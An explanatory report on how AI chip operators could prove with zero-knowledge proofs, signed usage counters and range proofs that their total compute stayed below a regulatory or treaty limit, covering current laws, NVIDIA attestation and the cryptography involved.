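# Zero-knowledge proofs that AI chip usage stayed below a compute limit

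## What would an operator prove, and to whom?

An operator, meaning a company or government that runs AI chips, could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its chips together performed no more than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how much any one chip performed. The verifier, who checks the proof, may be a regulator, a treaty partner or an outside auditor. Each chip would keep a usage counter, a number that only rises as the chip works, and would sign readings of it. The operator would keep the readings private and give the verifier a short mathematical proof that their sum is within the limit. Nobody has announced a working system of this kind, although blockchain companies use much of the same cryptography every day.

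The method is meant for two parties with conflicting interests. AI developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and they closely guard the count for a training run. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that publishing such figures has a competitive downside, which the report gives as the reason laboratories usually keep them secret. Records for each chip would reveal more than a total does. A rival could use them to work out how large a cluster is, when a training run began and how fully the engineers use the hardware.

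The verifier has no reason to take the operator's word. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", and lists the size of computing resources among the things to attest to. Distrust is greater between states. As the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, each side of a treaty restricting AI would have an incentive to cheat, and the technical tools for detecting cheating are not ready to deploy.

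### The limits that exist

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties but do not limit how much compute a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier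 AI Models*. Its final version follows California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

The United States currently has no federal threshold. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud providers with very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, objected in late November that this cutoff could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In December Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar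 Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all three rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

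A proof built on usage counters would not fit these laws exactly, because the laws count computation per model, while a counter measures it per chip and does not record which model it was for. If a whole fleet of chips stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP over three months, no model can have received more than that from the fleet in those months. But a fleet can pass 10²⁶ FLOP without training anything, just by answering customers' questions. A model can also cross the legal threshold while each fleet total stays below it, if its developer spreads the training run over two reporting periods or over chips that belong to two operators. A limit on a fleet is therefore a separate rule, which so far appears in proposals such as the "Global Compute Pause Button" scheme that Ansari describes, which includes FLOP caps.

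### Disclosure with an auditor

Two proposals from November 2026 would get the same information through ordinary auditing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for instance between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. He argues that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor therefore has to establish both that the monitored compute is used as declared and that the company has no unmonitored compute.

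Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could report its compute use. The company logs every workload with its GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip), the type of chip, the time window and, depending on the kind of work, the user, model, code and data. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sorts the workloads by whether they advance AI capabilities. Then it publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks it. In their example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. In a summary of the plan with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by about a year. They consider their baseline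 method too weak to verify a slowdown under pressure to cheat, and think that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

Anthropic already publishes a breakdown of this sort for its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures.

An auditor of this kind can determine what the compute was used for, which a usage counter cannot show. But someone outside the company has to see logs containing its code, datasets and customers' activity, or at least enough of them to test the rest. A company may grant that access to an auditor under contract, but it is hard to imagine a government granting it to a rival's inspectors. A zero-knowledge proof would show only that total compute stayed below the limit, but the verifier would not need to see any log entries.

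### A fleet of 10,000 chips

One example will serve throughout. An operator has 10,000 identical chips, each with a peak speed of 2×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the reporting period is 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. A chip that ran flat out for the whole period would perform 1.56×10²² FLOP, and the fleet 1.56×10²⁶. (The fleet's combined peak, 2×10¹⁹ operations per second, is a fifth of the cluster size at which the revoked US order called on cloud providers to report.)

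The limit, written T, is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the fleet would exceed it at an average activity above about 64%. Suppose the true average is 60%. The total is then 9.33×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP below the limit. About 430 of the chips could do that much computation in 90 days at full speed, so a few hundred uncounted chips would be enough to make the operator's claim false.

### The tools

A **hash function** turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, usually 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unguessable message from its hash, or to find two messages with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a long document, because changing even one letter of the document changes the hash.

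The holder of a private key can use it to compute a **digital signature** on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but cannot make one. In the proposed scheme, each chip holds a private attestation key and signs messages that give its identity, counter value, time and firmware version. A message together with its signature is a signed reading. To show the verifier that the key is in a real chip, the manufacturer signs the chip's public key, directly or through intermediate keys. These signatures form a certificate chain back to one publicly known root key.

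A **Merkle tree** compresses a long list into one hash. To build one from the registry, the agreed list of chips that the operator must count, the operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For 10,000 chips this takes 14 levels. To show that a given chip is on the list, the operator only needs to supply the 14 neighbouring hashes on the path from that chip to the root, 448 bytes in all, so that the verifier can recompute the path.

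A **commitment** is a published value that hides a number and prevents its maker from later claiming that the number was different. A simple way to build one is to hash the number together with a random blinding value. Without the blinding value, someone could find a counter reading by hashing every possible value until one matched. If the example's chips counted in billions of FLOP, one chip's usage over the period would have about 1.56×10¹³ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion hashes a second would run through them all in a little over four hours. Mixing in 256 random bits makes this search infeasible.

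Most of these proofs do their arithmetic in a **finite field**. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 up to one less than some prime, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. If the prime is 23, then 20 + 5 = 2. Every number except zero has an exact reciprocal, so division works without rounding. But the field has no useful notion of "less than", because large sums wrap around to small ones. To show that a hidden total is below a limit, an operator therefore also needs a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a stated interval.

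A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It has three defining properties. Completeness means that an honest operator can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced everything it sees during the proof by itself, without the operator's secret data, so it learns nothing about that data from the proof.

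A protocol that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised in the late 1980s has all three. It can be followed with small numbers. The operator claims to know an exponent x for which 2ˣ leaves the remainder 13 when divided by 23. Its secret is x = 7, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5×23 + 13. The operator picks another exponent at random, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The operator multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds the random exponent to get 3×7 + 5 = 26. It can reduce this to 4 before sending it, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier accepts the 4 because 2⁴ and 9×13³ both leave the remainder 16.

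An operator that did not know x could prepare for one particular challenge but not for two, because correct answers to two different challenges on the same opening message would let anyone calculate x. With 11 possible challenges, such an operator would guess the right one to prepare for one time in eleven, so real systems use 2¹²⁸ or more. The conversation does not reveal x, because someone who knew the challenge in advance could produce one that looks just like it without knowing x, by choosing the final answer first and working backwards to an opening message that fits.

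That also means that a record of the conversation convinces only the verifier who picked the challenge. A second treaty partner who received the record a year later could not tell it from a fake. The **Fiat-Shamir transform** solves this by having the operator replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of the statement and all the messages so far, here the 13 and the 9. The operator cannot learn the challenge before it has fixed the opening message, so it cannot work backwards from the challenge. The result is a single file that any number of verifiers can check at any time.

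Schnorr's protocol proves one particular kind of statement. To prove a more complex one, such as "these signatures are valid and these numbers add up to less than T", the operator first writes it as a **circuit**, a list of equations over a finite field. Each equation is called a constraint, and the number of constraints is a rough measure of how much computation it takes to make the proof. For example, the constraint b×(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be either 0 or 1. Many proof systems then combine all the constraints into one equation between polynomials and test it at a random point, so one quick test can replace millions of separate ones. Two different polynomials of degree 100 million can agree at no more than 100 million points, and a field may have around 2²⁵⁵ points, so the chance that a false equation passes is below 10⁻⁶⁸.

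### The claim

The operator's claim can now be put exactly. Both sides know the following:

- the registry, as a Merkle root over the n chips that the operator must count, with the model of each;
- the manufacturer's root public key;
- the start and end of the reporting period;
- the limit T;
- for each chip model, a factor f that converts one count into FLOP.

Only the operator knows the opening and closing readings, the signatures on them, and whatever certificates link each chip's key to the manufacturer. Write aᵢ for the opening counter value of chip i, bᵢ for its closing value and fᵢ for the factor of its model. The operator claims to know, for every chip i in the registry, an opening and a closing reading that carry that chip's identity and the right times, with valid signatures under a key that the manufacturer certified, such that no bᵢ is smaller than aᵢ and

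f₁(b₁ − a₁) + f₂(b₂ − a₂) + … + fₙ(bₙ − aₙ) ≤ T.

The factor f is needed because chips need not count in FLOP. A 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow after about two and a half hours at the example's peak speed, so a chip might instead count billions of operations, or the clock cycles during which it was active. If it counts cycles, f has to be the largest number of operations that chip model can perform in one cycle. The sum is then an upper bound, which favours the verifier over the operator, because a chip that was busy but computing slowly counts as if it had run at its peak.

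The operator has to prove that it knows valid signatures, just as in Schnorr's protocol it proves that it knows x. A proof that they merely exist would be worthless, because in the usual signature schemes a valid signature exists mathematically for practically any message under any key, including a reading that the chip never produced. Without the chip's private key, the operator has no feasible way to obtain a signature that the chip did not make.

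For the fleet of 10,000 chips, the claim involves 20,000 signatures on readings, not counting certificates. The sum takes only a few tens of thousands of additions and multiplications by public factors. Nearly all the work is proving that the 20,000 signatures are genuine without revealing the readings.

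## What would the chips have to sign, and what do they sign today?

Today's AI chips can sign statements about the firmware they are running, but not about how much they have computed. Usage figures come instead from ordinary software on the operator's servers. The operator's proof needs one signed message that ties a usage figure to a particular chip in a known state.

### What an NVIDIA chip signs now

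NVIDIA's data-centre chips, from the H100 generation on, can produce a signed report on their own state, which is called attestation. NVIDIA designed it for customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and want evidence that nobody has tampered with them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) reconstructs the process on the H100 from patents, talks and experiments with the open-source part of the driver.

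NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacturing, and the chip derives its attestation key from measurements it takes at startup. A verifier requests a report over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that hardware components use to identify themselves and report their state. The chip returns 64 records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain behind it, then compares the hashes with the expected values that NVIDIA publishes.

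The signature scheme is ECDSA with the elliptic curve P-384 and the hash function SHA-384. NVIDIA (2025) lists the same curve and hash for its network devices. Checking these signatures inside a zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation.

After checking a report, NVIDIA's software issues its findings as a list of claims. Version 3.0 of the list, in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, has 31 entries per chip, including the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver version, whether debugging is enabled and whether the hashes matched. None gives a usage count, uptime, a boot count or a time read from the chip's own clock. NVIDIA packages the claims as Entity Attestation Tokens, and the standard for that format already defines optional fields for uptime and boot count.

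### Where usage figures come from

Operators measure usage with a separate program, NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which runs on the server that the chip is plugged into. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling* page, DCGM reads hardware counters and by default reports once a second what fraction of the time various parts of the chip were active. These figures are averages over an interval, so operators have to calculate a total from them. An administrator can pause collection for the whole server with one command, for example to run a debugging tool, and DCGM then returns blank values until collection resumes.

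NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service now offers both usage data and attestation. A program on the host streams usage, temperature and error data to NVIDIA's cloud, mostly from DCGM and related sources. Once a day, or on request, the service also runs an attestation check that returns a pass or a fail. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper (the H100's generation). A pass shows that a genuine chip has approved firmware, but not that the usage figures are true. The chip never signed those figures, and the customer installs and runs the open-source program that reports them, so could alter it.

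According to Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, the counters themselves are no safer than the software that reads them. They write that counters on current chips, including the H100, "can be reset, forged, or suppressed by a privileged host", and that no sealed log exists. They say this in their introduction and do not test it, but the pause command shows that suppressing the figures, at least, takes no special skill. Under a compute limit, the privileged host belongs to the operator, who has a reason to cheat.

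Monfared and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't use the counters. An outside challenger sends the chip puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and times the answers. If another workload occupies the chip, the answers come back late. The method can suggest that a chip is busy even when neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy, but they offer it as a heuristic indicator and don't claim that it resists a determined adversary. It also doesn't produce a usage total that an operator could prove was below a limit.

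### The missing message

A signed reading would need six fields. Three have a counterpart in NVIDIA's attestation today.

| Field | What an operator could do without it | In NVIDIA's attestation today |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Submit an idle chip's reading in place of a busy chip's | Yes |
| Usage counter | Claim any amount of usage | No |
| Secure time | Take the closing reading early and go on computing | No |
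| Boot count | Restart a chip to wipe its count, and hide the restart | No |
| Firmware hash | Load firmware that counts only part of the work | Yes |
| Verifier's nonce | Reuse an old reading with a lower count | Yes |

A nonce is a random number that the verifier issues and the chip includes in the message it signs. Nobody could have known the number before the verifier issued it, so the chip must have made the reading afterward. The operator can show that its readings were also made before a deadline by publishing commitments to all of them by then. Suppose the verifier announces a nonce at the end of each reporting period and allows one hour for publishing the commitments. The example fleet of 10,000 chips could perform at most 7.2×10²² FLOP in that hour, less than 0.1% of the limit. Even that work is counted in one period or the other if each closing reading also serves as the next period's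 opening reading. With this procedure the verifier would not have to trust the chip's clock, though a secure clock is still useful for chips that cannot answer within the hour.

The boot count matters because a counter held in ordinary memory resets to zero when the power goes off. A chip could run for 80 days, restart, and run for ten more, and its final reading would cover only the last ten days. If the reading includes the boot count, the verifier can tell that the chip restarted. It can then require readings from just before and just after each restart, and count any gap as if the chip had run at full speed.

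A better design would keep the counter through restarts, but flash memory wears out if a chip writes to it constantly. The chip could instead store a value slightly ahead of the true count, for example by an hour's work, and write a new one only when the count catches up. After a restart, it would resume from the stored value. A power cut could then add up to an hour's work to the total, but no restart could lower it.

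The verifier would use the firmware hash to identify the code that produced the count, since the chip's startup checks accept any firmware signed by NVIDIA. As Gu and colleagues point out, signed firmware can still have known flaws, so the verifier would also need a list of versions it has examined. The chip could also be running different firmware from what it reports. In *Part II* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

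Device identity establishes which chip signed a reading, but not where that chip is. NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list relay and substitution attacks, in which one device answers for another, among the open problems in attesting whole racks of chips. These attacks are less dangerous when counting usage than when a customer sends secret data to a rented chip, because a reading relayed from a distant chip still shows that chip's own count. But the chips the reading was supposed to cover may be doing uncounted work elsewhere.

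The existing attestation report could include the counter, because SPDM allows a record to hold raw data instead of a hash. But the report's 64 hashes alone take up about 3,000 bytes, and proving that a signature is valid requires recomputing the hash of the whole signed message. The six fields fit into little more than 100 bytes, so the proof would take much less computation if the chip signed them in a separate message. That message would have to start with a label so that nobody could pass it off as another message signed with the same key.

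### Who could add it

Signing a count may not require a new chip. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which has full access to the chip's state. NVIDIA could reprogram such a processor to keep a count and sign it. Outsiders could not, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Ansari considers reusing existing counters the cheapest design but the weakest against adversaries, because the counters were built for debugging and are exposed through firmware interfaces.

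Two sturdier designs need new hardware. One would scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down a usage allowance. Ansari reports that they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. Ansari says all on-chip metering needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, plus another four years for it to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development.

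NVIDIA may be reluctant to add a signed counter. When it announced its monitoring service, it stressed that customers opt in and that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A signed counter need not conflict with that promise, because the chip could sign a reading only when the operator asks, and the operator would keep the reading.

### What to count

The simplest option is the upper bound already described, which counts every active clock cycle at the chip's peak rate. This can overstate usage because NVIDIA's chips count a processing unit as active even while it waits for data from memory. If the example fleet performed 60% of its peak operations but was active 80% of the time, the bound would be 1.24×10²⁶ FLOP, above the 10²⁶ limit, and the operator could not prove compliance even though it had complied.

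Counting only the cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are active gives a tighter upper bound on the number of operations. In a test run from NVIDIA's documentation, an older chip, the A100, had these units active about 93% of the time and performed about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The bound would be 93% of the chip's advertised peak of 312 trillion, or 290 trillion, about 15% more than it performed. Some of that gap may come from the chip running below its top clock speed, and counting cycles instead of seconds would correct for that.

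The format of the numbers also matters. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a bound that assumes the 8-bit rate for every cycle roughly doubles the count for a training run that uses 16-bit numbers. Separate counters for each format, each with its own conversion factor, would solve this, but they would lengthen the message and add a few multiplications to the proof.

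Performance counters that record operations would be more precise than cycle counts. Ansari reports that the H100 already has such counters for FLOP, instructions and data traffic. However, they were not designed to support a bound. Some chips cannot read certain metrics at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them and estimates each from samples. It could therefore miss a short burst of work between two samples.

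Alternatively, a guarantee processor could analyse the kernels, the programs that the host sends to the chip, and work out how many operations each one requires from its code and the size of its inputs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. Over 90 days that makes about 78 gigabytes per chip, although the processor could keep a running total and discard the rest. Some programs decide what to do next based on the data, so the processor has to count their operations as they run. It also has to trust the chip to run the kernel it received, or check by recomputing a random part of the results.

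Power consumption is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it is a poor measure of FLOP because the energy per operation depends on the workload. If each chip in the example draws 700 watts, as an H100 does at full load, the 430 extra chips that would break the limit draw about 300 kilowatts, or 4% of the fleet's power. Ordinary changes in workload could hide a difference of that size. Power readings are more useful for checking a counter, because a chip that drew full power for three months but reported a low count would need an explanation.

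### Counting the work behind one model

A whole fleet's counters can be added up without double counting, because each chip counts only its own operations. Checking a legal threshold for a single model is harder, because the verifier needs the total computation that went into that model, which is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method for this that relies on an "interlock", a guarantee processor that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. The interlock might be a modified network card.

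Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message included only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 instead of the correct total of 3,000.

To avoid this, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Before the run starts, every chip switches off and on again, which clears its memory, and its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero. Each message between chips starts with the sender's entire log. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for those already there, keeps the higher of the two counts. A chip's count only rises, so the higher value already includes the lower one. In the example, A's log ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000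 for B, and the sum is right however often the two chips exchange data.

An entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for a cluster of a million chips comes to 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips routinely send one another. Some messages take so long to send that the chip keeps computing in the meantime. In that case the log includes an allowance for the extra operations, and the interlock stops the transfer if the chip exceeds that allowance.

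Data from outside is a harder problem, because a developer could save a half-trained model, feed it back in as "training data" and start again from a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could either record a hash of all incoming data, so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from, or refuse data that did not exist some months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP this way.

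The log omits work that never leaves a chip, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. It also reveals each chip's count to anyone who reads it, and the signed certificate that accompanies exported data contains the detailed log. To keep those counts secret, an operator would again need a zero-knowledge proof about their sum. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can already count the local chip's operations, so their method would extend a trustworthy counter rather than replace it.

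### Proving the training run itself

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method that needs no counter on the chip. The developer proves that it carried out a particular training run, and the number of operations can be calculated from the description of that run.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training data, the initial model and a detailed specification of one training step, which processes one batch of data and then adjusts the model. The specification stays secret. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain. An auditor installs a device that hashes all traffic on the network links between the servers.

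Later the auditor picks steps at random. For each one, the developer reruns the step from the saved model to recover the intermediate results. It then uses a zkVM, a proof system for ordinary programs, to prove that randomly chosen entries fit the specification, the published roots and the network traffic. If 1% of a result's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

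The same proof covers the compute limit. The developer commits to a maximum number of FLOP at the start. Each step proof adds the number of operations that the specification implies for that step to the running total, and shows that the result is still below the maximum. This takes one addition and one comparison per step, which is negligible compared with the rest of the computation.

The compute total is calculated from the specification, so a developer could hide compute by doing more than it declared. If the real model is larger, its weights do not fit the declared shapes and the proof for an early step fails. If there are extra steps, the network device detects more rounds of communication than the chain has entries. To catch extra data, the auditor asks for random inputs. If a developer hid ten times the declared data, two requests would expose it with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre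 and colleagues estimate that these checks cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run. Proving whole steps takes much more compute, about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs for one step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

Checking a random sample of steps catches widespread departures from the specification but can miss rare ones. If 1% of the steps departed from it, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen steps would miss all of them about four times in 100,000. If there were only one bad step among 100,000, the audit would miss it 99% of the time. This weakness is less serious for a compute limit, because a developer gains little by hiding a few steps.

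Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would slow training by roughly 2 to 10%. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Most of the slowdown comes from forcing the chips to produce exactly the same bits each time, which a re-run requires. They measured that part at 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. The hashing overhead is partly an estimate, and they describe their targets for the full system as "not yet measured". Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle there.

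With signed readings, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its keys secret and build an accurate counter, and trust the chip to resist tampering by an operator who has physical access to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies control such hardware, which makes it awkward for rival states to rely on. Under their scheme, the verifier relies on its own device on the network cables, but that device must cover every link between servers and cannot monitor traffic between chips inside one server. They also propose an interim version in which a network card signs the traffic hashes, which would be easier to install but would again require the verifier to trust a manufacturer's key.

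The training-run proposal so far applies only to dense pre-training, the initial training of a model that uses all its parameters for every input. It does not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. A usage counter would include all of these, and the work of answering customers' questions, without needing a description of them. To prove a limit on a whole fleet by the training-run method, an operator would need a comparable proof for every kind of work its chips do.

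## How can a hidden total be shown to lie below a limit?

The operator must prove that the sum of the readings is below a public limit without revealing the sum to the verifier. Hashes with blinding values can hide the readings, but they can't be added together. For example, the hashes of 3 and 5 don't help anyone compute the hash of 8. The operator therefore needs commitments that anyone can add without opening them, and then a range proof to show that the sum is below the limit.

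### Commitments that add

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen devised such a commitment in 1991. It works in a group, which is a set of elements together with a rule for "adding" any two of them to get a third. In practice the elements are points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it. Everyone agrees on two fixed points, G and H. To commit to a number v, the operator picks a random blinding value r and publishes

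C = vG + rH.

In the Schnorr example, the remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 23 form a group of 11 elements, in which "adding" two elements means multiplying them and taking the remainder. With G = 2 and H = 3, the commitment to v = 4 with r = 2 is 2⁴ × 3² = 144, which leaves the remainder 6. Someone who sees only the 6 learns nothing about v, because every value from 0 to 10 has a blinding value that gives 6. For v = 0, it is r = 8.

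The operator can't change the number later, because that would require a second pair v′ and r′ that gives the same C. Anyone who had both pairs could calculate the number h for which H = hG, since h = (v − v′)/(r′ − r). On a well-chosen curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, nobody knows a feasible way to find h without a large quantum computer. In the toy group h is 8, because 2⁸ leaves the remainder 3, and anyone who knows this can open a commitment to any number. To make sure nobody secretly knows h, the parties can derive H from the hash of a public phrase.

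If the operator also commits to 5 with r = 3, it gets 2⁵ × 3³ = 864, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. Multiplying the two commitments gives 6 × 13 = 78, which leaves 9. This is the commitment to 4 + 5 = 9 with the blinding value 2 + 3 = 5. In general, multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and raising a commitment to the power of a public number f gives a commitment to f times its number.

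The verifier can therefore do the accounting without seeing any readings. For each chip, it subtracts the commitment to the opening reading from the commitment to the closing reading and multiplies the result by the factor f for that chip model. It adds these results to get a commitment to the total, S, and subtracts that from T × G to get a commitment to T − S. The operator can compute this last commitment's blinding value by combining its own blinding values in the same way. The operator then only has to prove that the hidden T − S is not negative.

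The same addition works across reporting periods. Four quarterly commitments add up to a commitment to the year's total, so the operator could prove that it stayed below a yearly limit without any new readings. This closes one gap in a fleet limit, because an operator could no longer evade it by spreading a training run over two quarters. Anyone could also add two operators' commitments, but proving anything about the sum requires the combined total and blinding value, so the operators would need to share their totals and blinding values or run a joint protocol.

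The parties should fix the limit in advance. If the verifier could demand proofs for any limit it chose, it could halve the range of possible totals with each answer and learn the total to the nearest 10¹² FLOP after about 47 answers.

### The no-wrap condition

Numbers inside a commitment wrap around at q, the size of the group, as they do in a finite field. In the toy group, q is 11, so a commitment to −1 is the same as a commitment to 10. The operator therefore proves that T − S lies between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, where 2ⁿ is larger than T but far smaller than q.

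Suppose the operator exceeded the limit. T − S is then negative, and the group represents it as q + T − S. This number is normally enormous and fails the range proof. It could fall below 2ⁿ only if S were larger than q + T − 2ⁿ, so the proof is conclusive as long as S cannot get that large. If there are N chips, no factor exceeds F and every chip's count is between 0 and 2⁶⁴, it is enough that

N × F × 2⁶⁴ + 2ⁿ < q.

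In the example, N is 10,000, which is less than 2¹⁴. Even with factors as large as 2²⁰, the total stays below 2⁹⁸, while the group size is about 2²⁵⁶. This easily meets the condition, provided every term is bounded. A chip whose closing reading was lower than its opening reading, perhaps because a restart wiped its counter, would add a negative number and cancel other chips' work. The operator therefore also has to prove that each chip's count lies in the range, unless another part of the proof already ensures it.

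Cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts have the same problem. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, that a sender able to commit to a negative amount could create coins out of nothing.

### Choosing the unit

The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 87 bits to write down, while common range-proof software handles numbers of up to 64 bits. The example operator is 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP below the limit, and writing down that gap takes 83 bits. A 64-bit proof would work only if the gap were less than 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP, about what one chip performs in two and a half hours.

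Using a coarser unit solves this. In units of 10¹² FLOP, the limit is 10¹⁴, which takes 47 bits. Blockstream's blog post *Bulletproofs* describes the same method for fitting confidential payment amounts into a 32-bit range.

The parties then need a rule for remainders, the operations too few to advance a chip's counter. Suppose each counter goes up by one after every 10¹² operations, which takes half a millisecond at peak speed. The difference between two readings can fall short of the true count by almost one unit, so the total for 10,000 chips can fall short by almost 10,000 units. If the verifier lowers the limit by 10,000 units, a proof that the measured total is below the lowered limit also shows that the true total is below the original one. The operator loses a ten-billionth of its allowance.

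Rounding the factors can cause a larger error. Suppose the chips count clock cycles and run at 1.6 GHz, which at peak speed means 1.25 million FLOP per cycle. If the counter goes up once per million cycles, each step represents 1.25 units of 10¹² FLOP. The factor must be a whole number, and rounding it up to 2 would overstate usage by 60%. With a unit of 10⁹ FLOP, the factor is exactly 1,250 and the limit becomes 10¹⁷, which takes 57 bits and still fits.

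### How Bulletproofs work

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) designed Bulletproofs, the most widely used range proof, to hide payment amounts. It turns the statement "this hidden number has at most 64 bits" into a single equation, then shrinks the proof of that equation by repeated halving.

To prove that a hidden number lies in a 4-bit range (0 to 15), the operator writes it in bits. If the number is 6, its bits, starting with the lowest, are (0, 1, 1, 0), because 6 = 0×1 + 1×2 + 1×4 + 0×8. The operator then makes a second list by subtracting 1 from every entry, which gives (−1, 0, 0, −1). Each entry in the first list times its partner in the second must be zero, which is true only if the entry is 0 or 1. Without this check, the operator could also write 6 as (0, 3, 0, 0), because 3×2 = 6. That list fails the check because the partner of 3 is 3 − 1 = 2, and their product is not zero.

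A 64-bit number requires 129 equations: 64 for the products, 64 for the subtraction, and one to show that the bits represent the hidden number. The operator commits to both lists in one curve point, using a Pedersen commitment with a separate fixed point for each entry. It also commits to two lists of random numbers that it will later use to mask the first two.

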